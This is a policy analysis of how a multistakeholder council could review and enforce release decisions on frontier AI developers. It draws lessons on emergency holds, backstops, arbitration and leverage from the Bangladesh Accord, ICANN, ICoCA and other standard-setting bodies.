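| Winter standard, from storm to entry into force | 1,324 | 8.7 |

Review periods under discussion for AI are shorter still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The average negotiated EPA rule took about as long as 11 reviews of 90 days or 72 reviews of 14 days.

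This comparison is partly unfair because the older bodies were writing general rules or interpreting a treaty, while a release review applies a rule to one model. A council could spend two years on its rules and still judge each model in two months, but it would need the rules ready before the model arrived. If members still disagreed about what counts as dangerous help with a pathogen, they would reopen the argument in every case, much as a dispute over the meaning of one treaty stopped the ILO's committee from reviewing any countries in 2012.

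Drafting is also harder to finish when the technology changes quickly, because a rule that names particular tests may be out of date before it takes effect. It would be safer for the full council to define the harms it wants to prevent and the level of risk it will accept, and to let technical staff update the tests.

### What staff and emergency panels can decide

Staff can check that a developer's file is complete, run the agreed tests and compare the results with the council's limits. These tasks take skill but don't require staff to choose between the groups' interests. The full council should decide how much risk to accept and whether to make an exception for a useful model.

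A temporary hold is the safest emergency decision to delegate. If the hold is a mistake, the council can lift it, and the developer loses some weeks of sales. A mistaken release of model files can't be reversed, so an emergency panel should have the power to delay a release but not to approve one early.

On the sixteen-member council in the earlier example, a developer gave 40 days' notice and the members voted on day 70, a month too late. Suppose staff could hold a release for 14 days when a test crossed a limit, and a panel with one member from each group could add another 31. The developer would have to wait until day 85, so the same vote on day 70 would stop the model in time. All four groups would also have taken part in the emergency decision, unlike in the version where the chair acted with two industry engineers.

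The hold needs an end date, or a cautious panel could block a model forever without a proper decision. But a fixed end date gives the developer a reason to answer questions slowly. One solution is to pause the countdown whenever the council is waiting for evidence from the developer.

Delegation can also cause disputes. The ILO's employers argued that the expert committee had no authority to interpret treaties and had undermined the groups' role in setting standards. The judges later agreed with the experts that the convention protects the right to strike, but only after 14 years of conflict. They did not define the right's scope. An AI council should state in advance which questions its staff may settle, and let any group appeal a disputed interpretation within a few days. The hold should remain during the appeal.

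### How a backstop changes the bargaining

When members know that another authority will decide if they cannot agree, they compare any deal with the decision they expect from that authority. In 1991, for example, the EPA proposed that a power plant near the Grand Canyon cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, measured over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted 90%, measured over three hours. Neither side liked the proposal, so both had a reason to look for something better. Coglianese reports that after two months of intense talks they agreed on 90% averaged over a year, which gave the groups a deeper cut and the plant more flexibility. Irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity had not taken part in the talks and sued over the resulting rule, but the court upheld it.

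A backstop that favours one side, by contrast, gives that side little reason to compromise. Industry has little reason to accept stricter testing if it expects a friendly minister to overrule the council, and civil society has little reason to give ground if it expects the minister to impose everything it wants. An unpredictable backstop may encourage cautious members to agree, but each side could also overestimate its chances and wait for the minister to decide.

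How long the backstop takes, and what happens in the meantime, can matter as much as its decision. Suppose industry wants as few days of testing as possible and civil society wants as many as possible. Both expect a regulator to choose 60 days if they can't agree, but the regulator needs six months. Suppose also that, if releases are allowed during the wait, each month is as good for industry as five fewer days of testing, and as bad for civil society. Industry would then accept at most 30 days and civil society would accept as few as 30, so they would settle on 30. If releases were on hold instead, each month would have the opposite effect and they would settle on 90. If the regulator took only one month, they would settle on 55 days with releases allowed and 65 with releases on hold.

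A fast backstop therefore leaves less to gain from delay. The ILO's backstop took 923 days to answer after the referral, and for 11 years before that, no majority had referred the question to it. During that time, the committee's silence on strikes was the default outcome. A council could avoid needing a majority for referral by sending a case to the backstop automatically on a fixed day, with a deadline for the answer.

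The effect of NERC's backstop is harder to interpret. Voters knew before the August 2024 ballot that the board might step in, and nearly half the weighted vote still went against the standard. Some may have thought a no vote was harmless because the board would act anyway, a risk that also arose in PJM's advisory votes. Others may have voted no to win changes, and the later draft did move towards what manufacturers could build. It took the board's actual intervention, a revised text and another vote to produce agreement.

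Whoever holds the backstop also gains power over ordinary decisions. NERC added Section 321 after FERC objected in 2010 that voters could block FERC's orders, and since then the segments have bargained knowing that a two-thirds vote is not always necessary. If government were one of four equal groups on an AI council and also held the backstop, it would have a second chance to win whenever the other groups refused its proposal. Ministers could deliberately let talks fail and then decide alone. Giving the backstop to an independent regulator or a specialist court would reduce this risk, provided it could obtain the evidence and rule within the hold period.

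## What makes decisions binding on powerful firms

Even a timely ruling from a backstop achieves nothing if the developer ignores it. Whether a firm obeys depends largely on what it would lose by refusing. Those losses can come from five main sources, and most bodies rely on more than one.

| Source of force | How it works | What a firm loses by refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law makes the rules compulsory | Money, a licence or, in some cases, its managers' liberty | Stops at the border |
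| Contract | The firm signs a promise that someone else can enforce | Whatever a court or arbitrator awards | Binds only those who sign, until it expires |
| Market access | A gatekeeper admits only firms that comply | Sales in that market | The firm can sell elsewhere |
| Purchasing power | Large customers buy only from firms that comply | Orders | Customers have to act together |
| Reputation | Someone publishes how the firm behaves | The trust of customers, staff and investors | Fades with public attention |

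NERC's grid standards are legally binding because federal law lets regulators fine utilities that break them. ICANN relies mainly on contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names. The Forest Stewardship Council depends on timber buyers who want its label. In each case, the power to bind firms comes from outside the voting rules, so a body can divide its votes equally and still have no way to make anyone comply.

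### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 garment workers. Western clothing brands had audited their suppliers for years without making the buildings safe. Three weeks later, unions and brands signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year contract. A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three representatives each from the unions and the companies, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. If members could not reach consensus, they decided by majority vote.

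Reinecke and Donaghey (2025) followed the Accord for eight years and drew on 143 interviews for *From Constructive Ambiguity to Escalating Commitment*. They report that the chair had no casting vote and that four NGOs attended without votes. The Bangladeshi government, factory owners and academics had no seats, so votes were equal only between brands and unions.

Under the contract, unions could take a brand to arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country. The brand had to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, and stop buying from any that still refused after warnings. An independent chief inspector decided what needed fixing and published the results, and the committee could not interfere without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

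Acting together gave the brands much more power over suppliers. Suppose a factory faces a $250,000 repair bill and earns $60,000 a year from each of five brands. If one brand left, it would take more than four years for the lost earnings to exceed the cost of the repairs. If all five left, the factory would lose $300,000 in the first year.

Even so, factories had completed only about 22% of the repairs after nearly two years, and 31% nine months later. The contract did not specify how hard a brand had to push its suppliers or who should pay. In mid-2015 campaigners published an analysis showing that almost 90% of H&M's suppliers were behind schedule. H&M was the most visible brand, though not the worst performer. The unions then wrote to about 40 brands that were doing badly, threatened 20 to 25 of them with formal charges and charged six.

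Leading brands also began to press the slower ones, because a disaster in any Accord factory would have hurt them all. The repair rate reached 77% by spring 2017 and more than 93% by early 2021. Reinecke and Donaghey attribute this progress to the combination of legal threats, publicity and pressure among brands, and call the Accord a rare success.

In October 2017, overall progress was around 80%, but only 120 of 1,699 factories had completed every repair from their first inspections, according to the trade publication Just Style. The unfinished repairs mattered because a factory that has fixed its wiring but still lacks a fire exit remains dangerous.

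### What the arbitrations showed

Two of the charges went to arbitration. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the steering committee could not reach a decision on the merits of either charge. In one case, the three union representatives found the charge had merit and the three brand representatives found it did not.

The committee's equal seats had produced a deadlock, and the accused brands argued that the unions could not go to arbitration because the contract required the committee to decide first. If the tribunal had agreed, three brand votes could have blocked every case against a brand. The tribunal instead ruled that the claims could proceed, so the right to arbitration kept the deadlock from ending the dispute in the brands' favor.

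Both brands settled before a full hearing, one after 525 days and the other after 464, according to the dates in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL, one of the two global unions that brought the cases, announced that one brand had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs in more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund. The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per factory, while Reinecke and Donaghey cite an estimate that full repairs cost between $120,000 and $320,000 in most factories. The settlement therefore mattered more as a warning to other brands than as a source of money.

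The cases also exposed poor drafting in the 2013 text, which left parts of the arbitration procedure unclear, and the proceedings went ahead under rules that the brands accepted for these disputes only. The 2018 agreement named The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator. An AI council would need to settle such details before its first dispute, since a developer with good lawyers could spend a year arguing about them.

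### Wages, jobs and the company-run alternative

Other studies give a more mixed picture of the reforms after Rana Plaza. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, compared garment workers with workers in other industries and found better working conditions but only a short-lived rise in women's wages. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had.

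That estimate covers the whole reaction, so it doesn't isolate the Accord's effect. Garment exports more than doubled between 2012–13 and 2022–23, but exports can grow while small factories close. If the estimate is even roughly right, safer buildings came with serious harm to people who lost factory work or never found it.

Union seats also did little to make the Accord familiar to workers. *Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman, 2019) reports a 2017 survey of 1,500 garment workers. About 80% of those in small factories and 40% of those in large ones had not heard of the Accord or its company-run rival. The unions on the committee had pursued safe and healthy workplaces, which more than 65% of the workers surveyed considered very important. Only 2% said the same of the right to join a union and bargain collectively.

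The Accord's rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, had 28 member companies, mainly American. They gave unions a limited role and made no legally binding commitment comparable to the Accord's. *When Industrial Democracy Meets Corporate Social Responsibility* (2017) compares the two and concludes that a company-led approach can solve problems effectively in the short run, but that lasting improvement requires workers' involvement.

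The Alliance's record supports the first half of that conclusion. By its own count, it had completed 93% of repairs when it closed in 2018. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* reports an experiment with its members that covered 84 factories. The companies enforced a legal requirement for joint worker-manager safety committees in 41 of them, chosen at random. Compliance with the law improved, as did measures of physical safety and awareness. Purchasing power can therefore change what suppliers do even when the buyers hold all the votes.

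The Accord and the Alliance are hard to compare directly because about half of the Alliance's factories also belonged to the Accord. In the workers' survey, only 1.5% of respondents worked in factories covered by the Alliance alone. The programmes differed most clearly in who could hold buyers to their promises. Under the Accord, unions could take a brand to arbitration, while Alliance members answered mainly to each other.

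### When the host country objected

Bangladeshi factory owners resented rules they had no vote on, and the government wanted the Accord to leave. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating there. The contract was binding on brands in their home courts, but it could not keep the Accord's Dhaka office open. Just Style reported that a deal with the factory owners allowed a 281-day transition. In June 2020 a local organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over inspections. Factory owners, brands and unions each have six seats on its board.

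The brands' legal duties continued after the handover until August 2021, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories*. Successor agreements then extended them. The latest, from November 2023, runs for three years and then renews automatically for three more, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The International Accord reports that by September 2026, 300 brands had signed, and they bought from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

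The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) counts 156,325 hazards found in 1,773 Bangladeshi factories by 30 June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81%, which leaves nearly 30,000 without a confirmed repair. The method changed in January 2026, so this rate isn't comparable with the 93% from 2021 and doesn't show that safety has declined.

The Accord also had power over suppliers only while its member brands bought from them. It expelled 114 critically unsafe factories, but half of them stayed open under the government's inspection programme, according to a 2019 post quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A factory that lost access to the Accord's brands could stay open if it found other customers. Similarly, a dangerous AI model could stay on the market if an AI council persuaded large companies to boycott it but everyone else could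 still buy it.

### The World Commission on Dams

The World Bank and the conservation network IUCN set up the World Commission on Dams in 1998, after years of protest over people displaced by large dams. Kader Asmal, a South African minister, chaired it. Its 12 members included the head of an engineering company that supplied dam projects, a former president of the dam industry's main association and Medha Patkar, a leader of the campaign against dams on India's Narmada river. The commission balanced supporters and critics of dams, but it did not give government, industry, academia and civil society fixed shares of the votes.

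Although the members were divided, they agreed on a single report in November 2000, to which Patkar added a comment of her own. They acknowledged the benefits of dams but concluded that the social and environmental harm had often been unacceptable, and they set out 26 guidelines for future projects. For example, projects that affect Indigenous and tribal peoples should go ahead only with their free, prior and informed consent.

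India, China and Turkey, all major dam builders, rejected the World Commission on Dams' report. The Chinese member had already left the commission. The World Bank supported the report's broad values but treated its guidelines as a reference, not as conditions for loans. This was the most damaging refusal, because the Bank had helped create the commission and could have used its loans to enforce the guidelines. But the Bank answers to its member governments, some of which wanted to keep building dams.

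The members served as individuals, so their agreement committed no company, campaign or state. That probably made compromise easier, as it may have for the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association. It also meant that nobody had to act on the finished report. The Accord's committee had a far less varied membership and much narrower aims, but its brands had signed a contract before the first inspection.

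The guidelines later gained some force. A 2004 EU law on carbon trading required member states to ensure that hydroelectric projects above 20 megawatts respected international guidelines, including the commission's, before approving them as sources of carbon credits. This gave developers who wanted to sell those credits in Europe a financial reason to follow a report that their own governments might have rejected. An AI council without legal powers could gain influence in the same way if a regulator wrote its standards into law or a large buyer put them in its contracts. But the council would not control when others adopted its standards or which parts they chose.

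### Private security companies

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees private security companies, such as those that guard embassies and convoys in war zones. Demand for oversight grew after guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Companies began signing a code of conduct in 2010, and the association was founded in 2013.

ICoCA's board is close to the equal-seat model, with four directors each from governments, companies and civil society, though none from academia. If the directors can't reach consensus, a decision needs eight of the 12 votes, including at least two from each group. Any three directors from the same group can therefore block a decision. This protects civil society, but it also lets the regulated companies veto stricter oversight without any outside votes. On the hypothetical 20-seat council, industry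 needed two outside votes to block a rule under a two-thirds threshold.

The association certifies companies, monitors them and handles complaints. If a company breaks the code, the board can demand corrections, suspend it or expel it, but can't fine it or revoke its licence. Expulsion mainly hurts companies whose clients insist on membership.

Some important clients require private security companies to join the association that oversees the industry's code of conduct. The US State Department made membership a condition of its main contract for protecting diplomats, and UN guidelines on hiring armed guards refer to the code. Since 2015, Swiss law has also required security companies based in Switzerland to commit to the code if they work abroad. The US Defense Department, another major client, required its contractors to follow a related management standard but not to join the association.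 Russia's Wagner Group never joined, and the governments it worked for did not ask it to.

Early membership figures suggest that many companies avoid oversight when they can. By the time the association opened, 708 companies had signed the code, but only 135, fewer than one in five, became founding members. Membership required fees and monitoring, whereas signing had required little. Some of the companies that didn't join may simply have been small firms that no longer needed the code.

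ICoCA's governments are unusual members because they are also customers and lawmakers. They can vote for a rule and then make it binding on the firms they hire by writing it into their contracts. When they don't, their four seats add little to the association's power.

### The review of 40 initiatives

The most sweeping criticism of such bodies came from MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard human rights clinic. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments. It drew on the initiatives' published rules on governance, monitoring and complaints, as well as interviews, earlier studies and a decade of the group's own work.

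In its review, MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives had not been effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or giving victims a remedy. Few gave a place on their governing bodies to the people whose rights were at stake. Many relied on weak monitoring, and their complaints systems rarely led to compensation or other redress. MSI Integrity accepted that initiatives could help companies and critics learn from each other and build trust, but warned governments not to treat them as a substitute for regulation.

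A review of rules and documents can show that an initiative lacks the power to punish, but not how companies would have behaved without the initiative. The 40 initiatives also differed in their membership and voting, so the review doesn't test the effect of equal seats. If an initiative with equal votes and no sanctions fails, the lack of sanctions could be the reason. The Accord suggests that balanced votes can coexist with real enforcement, at least when the dispute concerns visible defects that engineers can measure.

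Defenders of these initiatives replied that many were designed to complement governments, so the review had judged them against a goal they were never meant to meet. They also argued that where governments refuse to regulate, the alternative may be no rules at all. This defence is reasonable for a forestry label in a country with weak courts, but less convincing for a technology that could do catastrophic damage, because a body that only encourages good conduct might reassure the public without reducing the danger.

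### If an AI developer leaves, moves or refuses

A developer that dislikes a council's ruling could leave the council, move its business to another country, or stay and disobey. If a developer leaves a voluntary council, the council can only publicize its departure. A contract could make leaving slow and expensive. Developers could agree to give two years' notice, during which every ruling would still apply, and to let the outside groups take them to arbitration, as the unions could with the brands. Courts in most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention.

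It is less clear why developers would sign. One brand's representative told Reinecke and Donaghey that companies had joined the Accord "with a gun to our heads", because of the enormous public pressure after Rana Plaza. Safety advocates can't plan on a comparable AI disaster, and the first one might be too large to learn from. Developers might still sign to avoid a stricter law, or to make sure their rivals faced the same limits.

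A statute can bind a developer without its consent. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. If releasing a model early were worth $2 billion, the company could pay the maximum fine and still profit. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, which is harder for a company to budget for than a fine.

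Moving the head office would not defeat a law of this kind, because it applies to models placed on the European market wherever the developer is based. Moving data centres would also be difficult, because they are slow to build and need large supplies of power. The developer could instead stop selling in Europe. If a safety delay would cost it $300 million and the market demanding the delay is worth $150 million a year, it might give up that market for a year or more. If three markets of that size demanded the same delay, leaving all of them would cost $450 million in the first year, more than the delay itself. Governments would then be using the brands' method, which has the same weakness here. If one large government offers an exemption, the developer can keep selling there without the delay.

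None of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally. For such models, the developer's home country matters most, because its courts can enforce orders against the company's offices, data centres and managers. A council in a country without a leading developer would need the home government's cooperation, and that government might see its developers as a national advantage.

Buyers have less leverage over AI developers than clothing brands had over factories in Bangladesh. About 200 brands bought from more than 1,600 factories there, and a brand could often switch suppliers. In frontier AI, a handful of developers sell to millions of customers, few of whom could influence a developer alone. Governments and large companies could write a council's rules into their contracts, as some of ICoCA's clients do. But an agency that already depends on one developer's model may be unable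 to cancel its contract without disrupting its own work.

The owners of computing capacity may have more leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so cloud companies could make compliance a condition of the lease. However, Google both owns capacity and develops frontier models, and cloud companies would lose revenue if they cut developers off, so they are unlikely to impose such a condition unless a law requires all of them to. Some proposals would also use access to the AI models themselves as leverage.

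### Few firms are easier to watch and harder to punish

Monitoring is much easier when there are few firms. The Accord had about 200 staff in Bangladesh for more than 1,600 factories, or roughly one person for every eight factories. With the same number of staff, a body overseeing five AI developers could assign a permanent team of 40 to each. Inspectors who stay with one company can learn its systems and notice changes that a visitor would miss, though they may also grow too close to it.

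Rival developers would also help enforce decisions. Each watches the others' releases, tries to hire their staff and loses business if a competitor gains months by skipping a test. In Bangladesh, once leading brands had put more staff and effort into getting their own suppliers to make repairs, they began to police the brands that had done less. With five developers, each would know that if it cheated, the other four could use that as an excuse to stop complying. This gives each a reason to comply and to report any that don't. Enforcement by rivals would work less well if new developers appeared outside the council, or if all five preferred weaker rules and agreed to keep quiet.

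Punishment is harder for the same reason. A brand could buy its shirts from another factory, so its threat to drop one was credible. Expelling a leading AI developer would free it from the council's rules, and banning its products could disrupt hospitals, schools and government offices. The developer might therefore expect the council to back down.

Smaller penalties would be more believable. The council could hold back one model and leave the rest on sale, or fine a developer for each day it withheld evidence. Members could also pay a deposit when they join and forfeit it if they leave during a dispute. A deposit of $500 million would deter a developer that expected to gain $300 million by leaving, but not one that expected to gain $2 billion. Binding the developers of the most valuable models would therefore require either a deposit too large for any of them to volunteer or a law that applied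 whether or not they remained members.

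## How ICANN makes and enforces decisions

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a Californian non-profit founded in 1998 that coordinates the internet's naming system. The root zone, at the top of that system, lists every top-level domain (the part of an address after the last dot) and the servers that hold its records. A computer looking for a .org address uses the list to find the .org servers. Anyone can set up a rival root, but few people would see the names in it, since nearly every network uses the existing one. ICANN needs no deposit to keep companies in its system, because they have almost nothing to sell outside it.

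ICANN decides which generic domains, such as .com or .shop, go on the list. Registries, which run these domains, and registrars, which sell names in them to the public, work under contracts with ICANN. Country domains such as .uk largely follow national rules. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) bar ICANN from regulating what websites publish and state that no government has given it regulatory authority.

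### Who has a vote

ICANN does not give government, industry, academia and civil society equal seats. Three supporting organisations make policy, one each for generic domain names, country domain names and internet addresses. Four advisory committees speak for governments, security experts, the operators of the root servers, and individual users. A board with 16 voting directors sits above these groups.

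| Who puts the director forward | Voting directors |
|---|---|
| Nominating committee | 8 |
| Address organisation | 2 |
| Country-names organisation | 2 |
| Generic-names organisation | 2 |
| Individual users | 1 |
| None (ICANN's president sits automatically) | 1 |

Government officials can't be directors, although the governments' committee sends a liaison who may speak but not vote. Academia has no seats of its own. The bylaws give the nominating committee 18 voting delegates, including six from business groups, five from the individual users' committee and one from the non-commercial users. Directors must act for ICANN as a whole, not for whoever nominated them.

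The council of the generic-names organisation, which makes most of the rules that bind companies, divides its votes between two houses.

| House | Group | Votes | Share if each house counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted parties | Registries | 3 | 21% |
| Contracted parties | Registrars | 3 | 21% |
| Contracted parties | Nominating committee's appointee | 1 | 7% |
| Non-contracted parties | Commercial users | 6 | 23% |
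| Non-contracted parties | Non-commercial users | 6 | 23% |
| Non-contracted parties | Nominating committee's appointee | 1 | 4% |

The four main groups look roughly equal, but three of them are mostly businesses. Universities and campaign groups share the non-commercial seats, and governments have no seats.

An ordinary motion needs a majority in each house, which means four of the seven votes in one and seven of the 13 in the other. Registries and registrars together hold six of the seven votes in their house, so the companies that a rule would bind can block it on their own. The six non-commercial members can't, because the other seven members of their house are enough for a majority. The council needs a supermajority to impose some new duties on contracted companies, but it can reach one even if all six non-commercial members vote no. One way is to win three-quarters of one house and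 a majority of the other, which takes only the six registry and registrar votes and the seven votes from the rest of the non-commercial members' house.

### What governments may do

Any national government can join the Governmental Advisory Committee. If the committee gives advice to which no member formally objects, the board needs the votes of 60% of its directors, or ten out of 16, to reject it. That is one vote more than an ordinary majority when all 16 attend. Rejecting a recommendation that the generic-names council passed by supermajority takes more than two-thirds of the board, or 11 votes, so on paper the council is harder to overrule than the governments.

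Chatham House, a British research institute, reports that European policymakers find it troubling for sovereign states to rank below the directors of a private corporation. The institute considers this more a problem in concept than in practice, partly because changes to the bylaws have gradually strengthened the governments' role. If the board rejects advice that the governments have agreed on, it must give its reasons and try to find a solution that both sides accept. Governments can also pass laws, and these mattered far more than their advice in ICANN's longest recent dispute.

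### One policy from proposal to contract

For decades, a public directory called WHOIS listed the registrant's name, address, phone number and email for most generic domain names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applied from 25 May 2018, put the companies that published this data at legal risk.

A new ICANN policy normally starts when the board, the council or an advisory committee requests a report on the issue. Staff have 45 days to prepare a first version. If the council decides to proceed, a working group drafts recommendations, takes public comments and sends a final report to the council. The council votes first and then the board, after which staff turn the recommendations into detailed requirements. Registries and registrars must comply because their contracts require them to follow policies made this way, including those adopted after they signed. A company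 that breaks a policy can receive a breach notice and eventually lose its contract.

GDPR left no time for this, but the contracts also let the board impose a temporary rule for up to a year when security or stability is at stake. The board did so, and the council then used an expedited process to write the replacement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2018 | The board adopts a temporary rule that hides most personal data |
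| 19 July 2018 | The council starts work on a permanent policy |
| 4 March 2019 | The council approves it |
| 15 May 2019 | The board adopts most of it |
| 21 February 2024 | ICANN publishes the detailed requirements |
| 21 August 2025 | Companies must comply |

The groups negotiated and approved the text in 228 days, and the board took another 72. The other 2,290 days, 88% of the total, came after the board's decision. As with the American winter standard for power plants, much of the delay had little to do with voting. The delay did less harm than it might have because an interim policy kept the temporary rule's requirements in place.

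Agreeing on who could see the hidden data proved much harder. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers wanted dependable access, privacy advocates wanted strict limits, and registrars feared fines for disclosing too much. In July 2020 the drafting team proposed a central system for handling requests, and the council approved it that September. In January 2022 ICANN's staff estimated that the system would cost $20 million to $27 million to build and between $14 million and $107 million a year to run. The board did not go ahead with it. In November 2023 ICANN launched a simpler pilot service that registrars could choose to join. Registrars still decided for themselves whether to release the data, as they had by default throughout the dispute. This arrangement suited registrars and privacy advocates better than investigators.

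ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of whether the directory meets the legitimate needs of law enforcement and safeguards the data of people who register names. They don't specify which aim should prevail when the two conflict.

ICANN's contracts could not override GDPR. On the day the law began to apply, ICANN asked a court in Bonn to make a German registrar keep collecting extra contact details, as its contract required, and the court refused. Governments had only an advisory role in ICANN's policy process, but this law changed what the companies under contract with ICANN could publish.

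### Contracts with large companies

ICANN has used its contracts to block a large sale. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the organisation that runs .org to a private equity firm for more than $1 billion. The .org contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Charities protested, and California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. In April 2020 the board withheld its consent, which ended the sale. The threat of action by the attorney general makes it hard to tell whether the board would have refused on its own.

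A month earlier, the board had approved a contract change that let Verisign, the company that runs .com, raise its wholesale price by up to 7% in four of every six years. Most of the more than 9,000 public comments opposed the change. The US Department of Commerce had already allowed the increases under a separate agreement. ICANN's contracts exclude prices from the policies that the council can impose, so the groups had no vote. Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years, mainly for security work. ICANN also gets most of its income from fees paid by registries and registrars, which gives it a financial interest in their business.

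These cases matter for AI because they concern a few valuable companies instead of hundreds of small ones. A council could divide its votes fairly and still have little influence if its staff negotiated the most important terms with each developer in private.

### The transfer from US oversight

The United States created the conditions for ICANN and then supervised it for 18 years. In a 1998 policy paper, the US government called for its control to end by 30 September 2000, but it kept control until October 2016. The Internet Governance Project (2024), an academic research group, describes more than a decade of turmoil inside ICANN before American control ended. In 2002, ICANN's president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it.

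During those years the Department of Commerce contracted ICANN to manage the root and related technical lists. Huston (2025), in *Internet Governance*, calls the self-governing arrangement an "insubstantive veneer" because the US government was overseeing the root zone in the background. Huston works within the system, as chief scientist at the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Other states had objected to the American role for years, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made that role more diplomatically damaging.

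On 14 March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced a suitable plan. It ruled out any plan that handed the role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation. A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities assembled the proposal.

| Members of the coordination group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Technical, address and security bodies | 13 |
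| Governments | 5 |
| Country-domain registries | 4 |
| Generic-names organisation | 3 |
| Generic-domain registries | 2 |
| Individual users | 2 |
| International Chamber of Commerce | 1 |

Seats in this group were far from equally divided. Technical organisations had 43% of them, governments had 17%, and academia had none of its own. Seats also mattered less than they would on a voting council, because the group worked by consensus and mainly combined plans that the users of the names, addresses and technical standards had written separately. Each community could therefore settle the part it understood.

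A second group designed a replacement for the American government's role as a check on ICANN's board. It received its charter in November 2014 and published its main proposal on 23 February 2016. The transfer took effect on 1 October 2016, 932 days after the announcement. Four American states tried and failed to stop it in court the day before.

The new check was the Empowered Community, an association of five bodies: the three supporting organisations, the individual users' committee and the governments' committee. It can remove directors, recall the whole board except the president, reject budgets and block changes to the bylaws. The board cannot change the most basic bylaws without the Community's approval. The Community can sue ICANN to enforce these powers.

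Each of the Empowered Community's five members has an equal say, so it is the nearest thing in ICANN to an equal-seat body. Governments are one of the five, although they have no vote on the board or the generic-names council. However, they can't take part in deciding whether to challenge a board action based on their own agreed advice, which stops them from using a vote to defend it. An AI council could apply the same rule to a group whose proposal is under appeal.

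The Empowered Community supervises ICANN but doesn't write its policies. It can't take a policy to independent review unless the organisation that approved the policy supports the challenge. Some of its recent work has been routine approvals. In a letter of 3 July 2026, the Empowered Community (2026) confirmed that it had accepted changes to the bylaws on how ICANN monitors its technical services, 61 days after the board adopted them. This shows that the process works when people agree, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if the five bodies tried to remove a board that wanted to stay.

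### Fourteen years between rounds

Companies can apply for new top-level domains only when ICANN opens a round. The 2012 round led to more than 1,200 new domains, according to ICANN (2026). The next round opened on 30 April 2026.

Work on the rules for that round began in December 2015. The working group took about five years to finish its report, and the board adopted most of the recommendations in March 2023. Preparing the application system and contracts took another three years. Some of this caution came from the bylaws, which require a review of competition and consumer trust after each round has run for a year. The review team must say which of its recommendations ICANN should carry out before opening another round.

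The delay benefited existing registries, which faced no further competitors from new generic domains while no round was open. This is another case in which the default outcome favoured companies already in the system, though it does not show that the registries caused the delay.

ICANN changed some rules between the 2012 and 2026 application rounds. In 2012, applicants who wanted the same domain could settle the dispute in a private auction, where the losers might be paid for withdrawing. National Law Review's *ICANN Announces Reveal Day and Key Deadlines for 2026 New gTLD Round* (2026) reports that ICANN has now banned these auctions and other private settlements. The new standard contract also defines registries' duties on abuse, stability and oversight more fully, according to CircleID's *Momentum Builds as the New gTLD Application Window Enters Its Final Weeks*, an article written from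 the industry's perspective.

There was still demand for new domains after the wait. CircleID's *ICANN Reveals 1,615 Active Applications for 2026 New gTLD Round* reports that 1,615 applications from 481 applicants were active when ICANN published them in October. ICANN (2026) announced that the public could comment from 17 November 2026 until 16 March 2027, and that people with specific legal grounds could file formal objections.

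### Complaints about independent review

Anyone directly harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review. The complainant and ICANN each choose one panellist, and those two choose a third. The panel decides by majority whether ICANN violated its articles of incorporation or bylaws, and the ruling is binding.

Sophia Bekele argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that winning a case under ICANN's Independent Review Process (IRP) often changes nothing. She founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa and was a party to the best-known case she describes. The company won a ruling that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws, but ICANN later gave the domain to a rival backed by the African Union. Bekele also alleges misconduct by ICANN's staff. She says no trial tested that evidence because a court held the company to its earlier argument that the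 review was its only forum.

Bekele gives other examples. The company that applied for .inc, .llc and .llp won its case and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied the applications. A dispute over .persiangulf lasted 11 years and cost more than $274,000 in panel fees. It ended in January 2026 because the complainant had dissolved in 2018, which nobody involved had noticed.

She picked these cases to support an argument, and they are few compared with the 1,200 domains that came out of the 2012 round. But she says a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees, so many applicants with a good case may never have filed for one. The bylaws also lend some support to her main complaint. Under them, the panel decides whether ICANN followed its own rules, not who should run a domain, so an applicant that wins its review can end up back before the board that rejected it.

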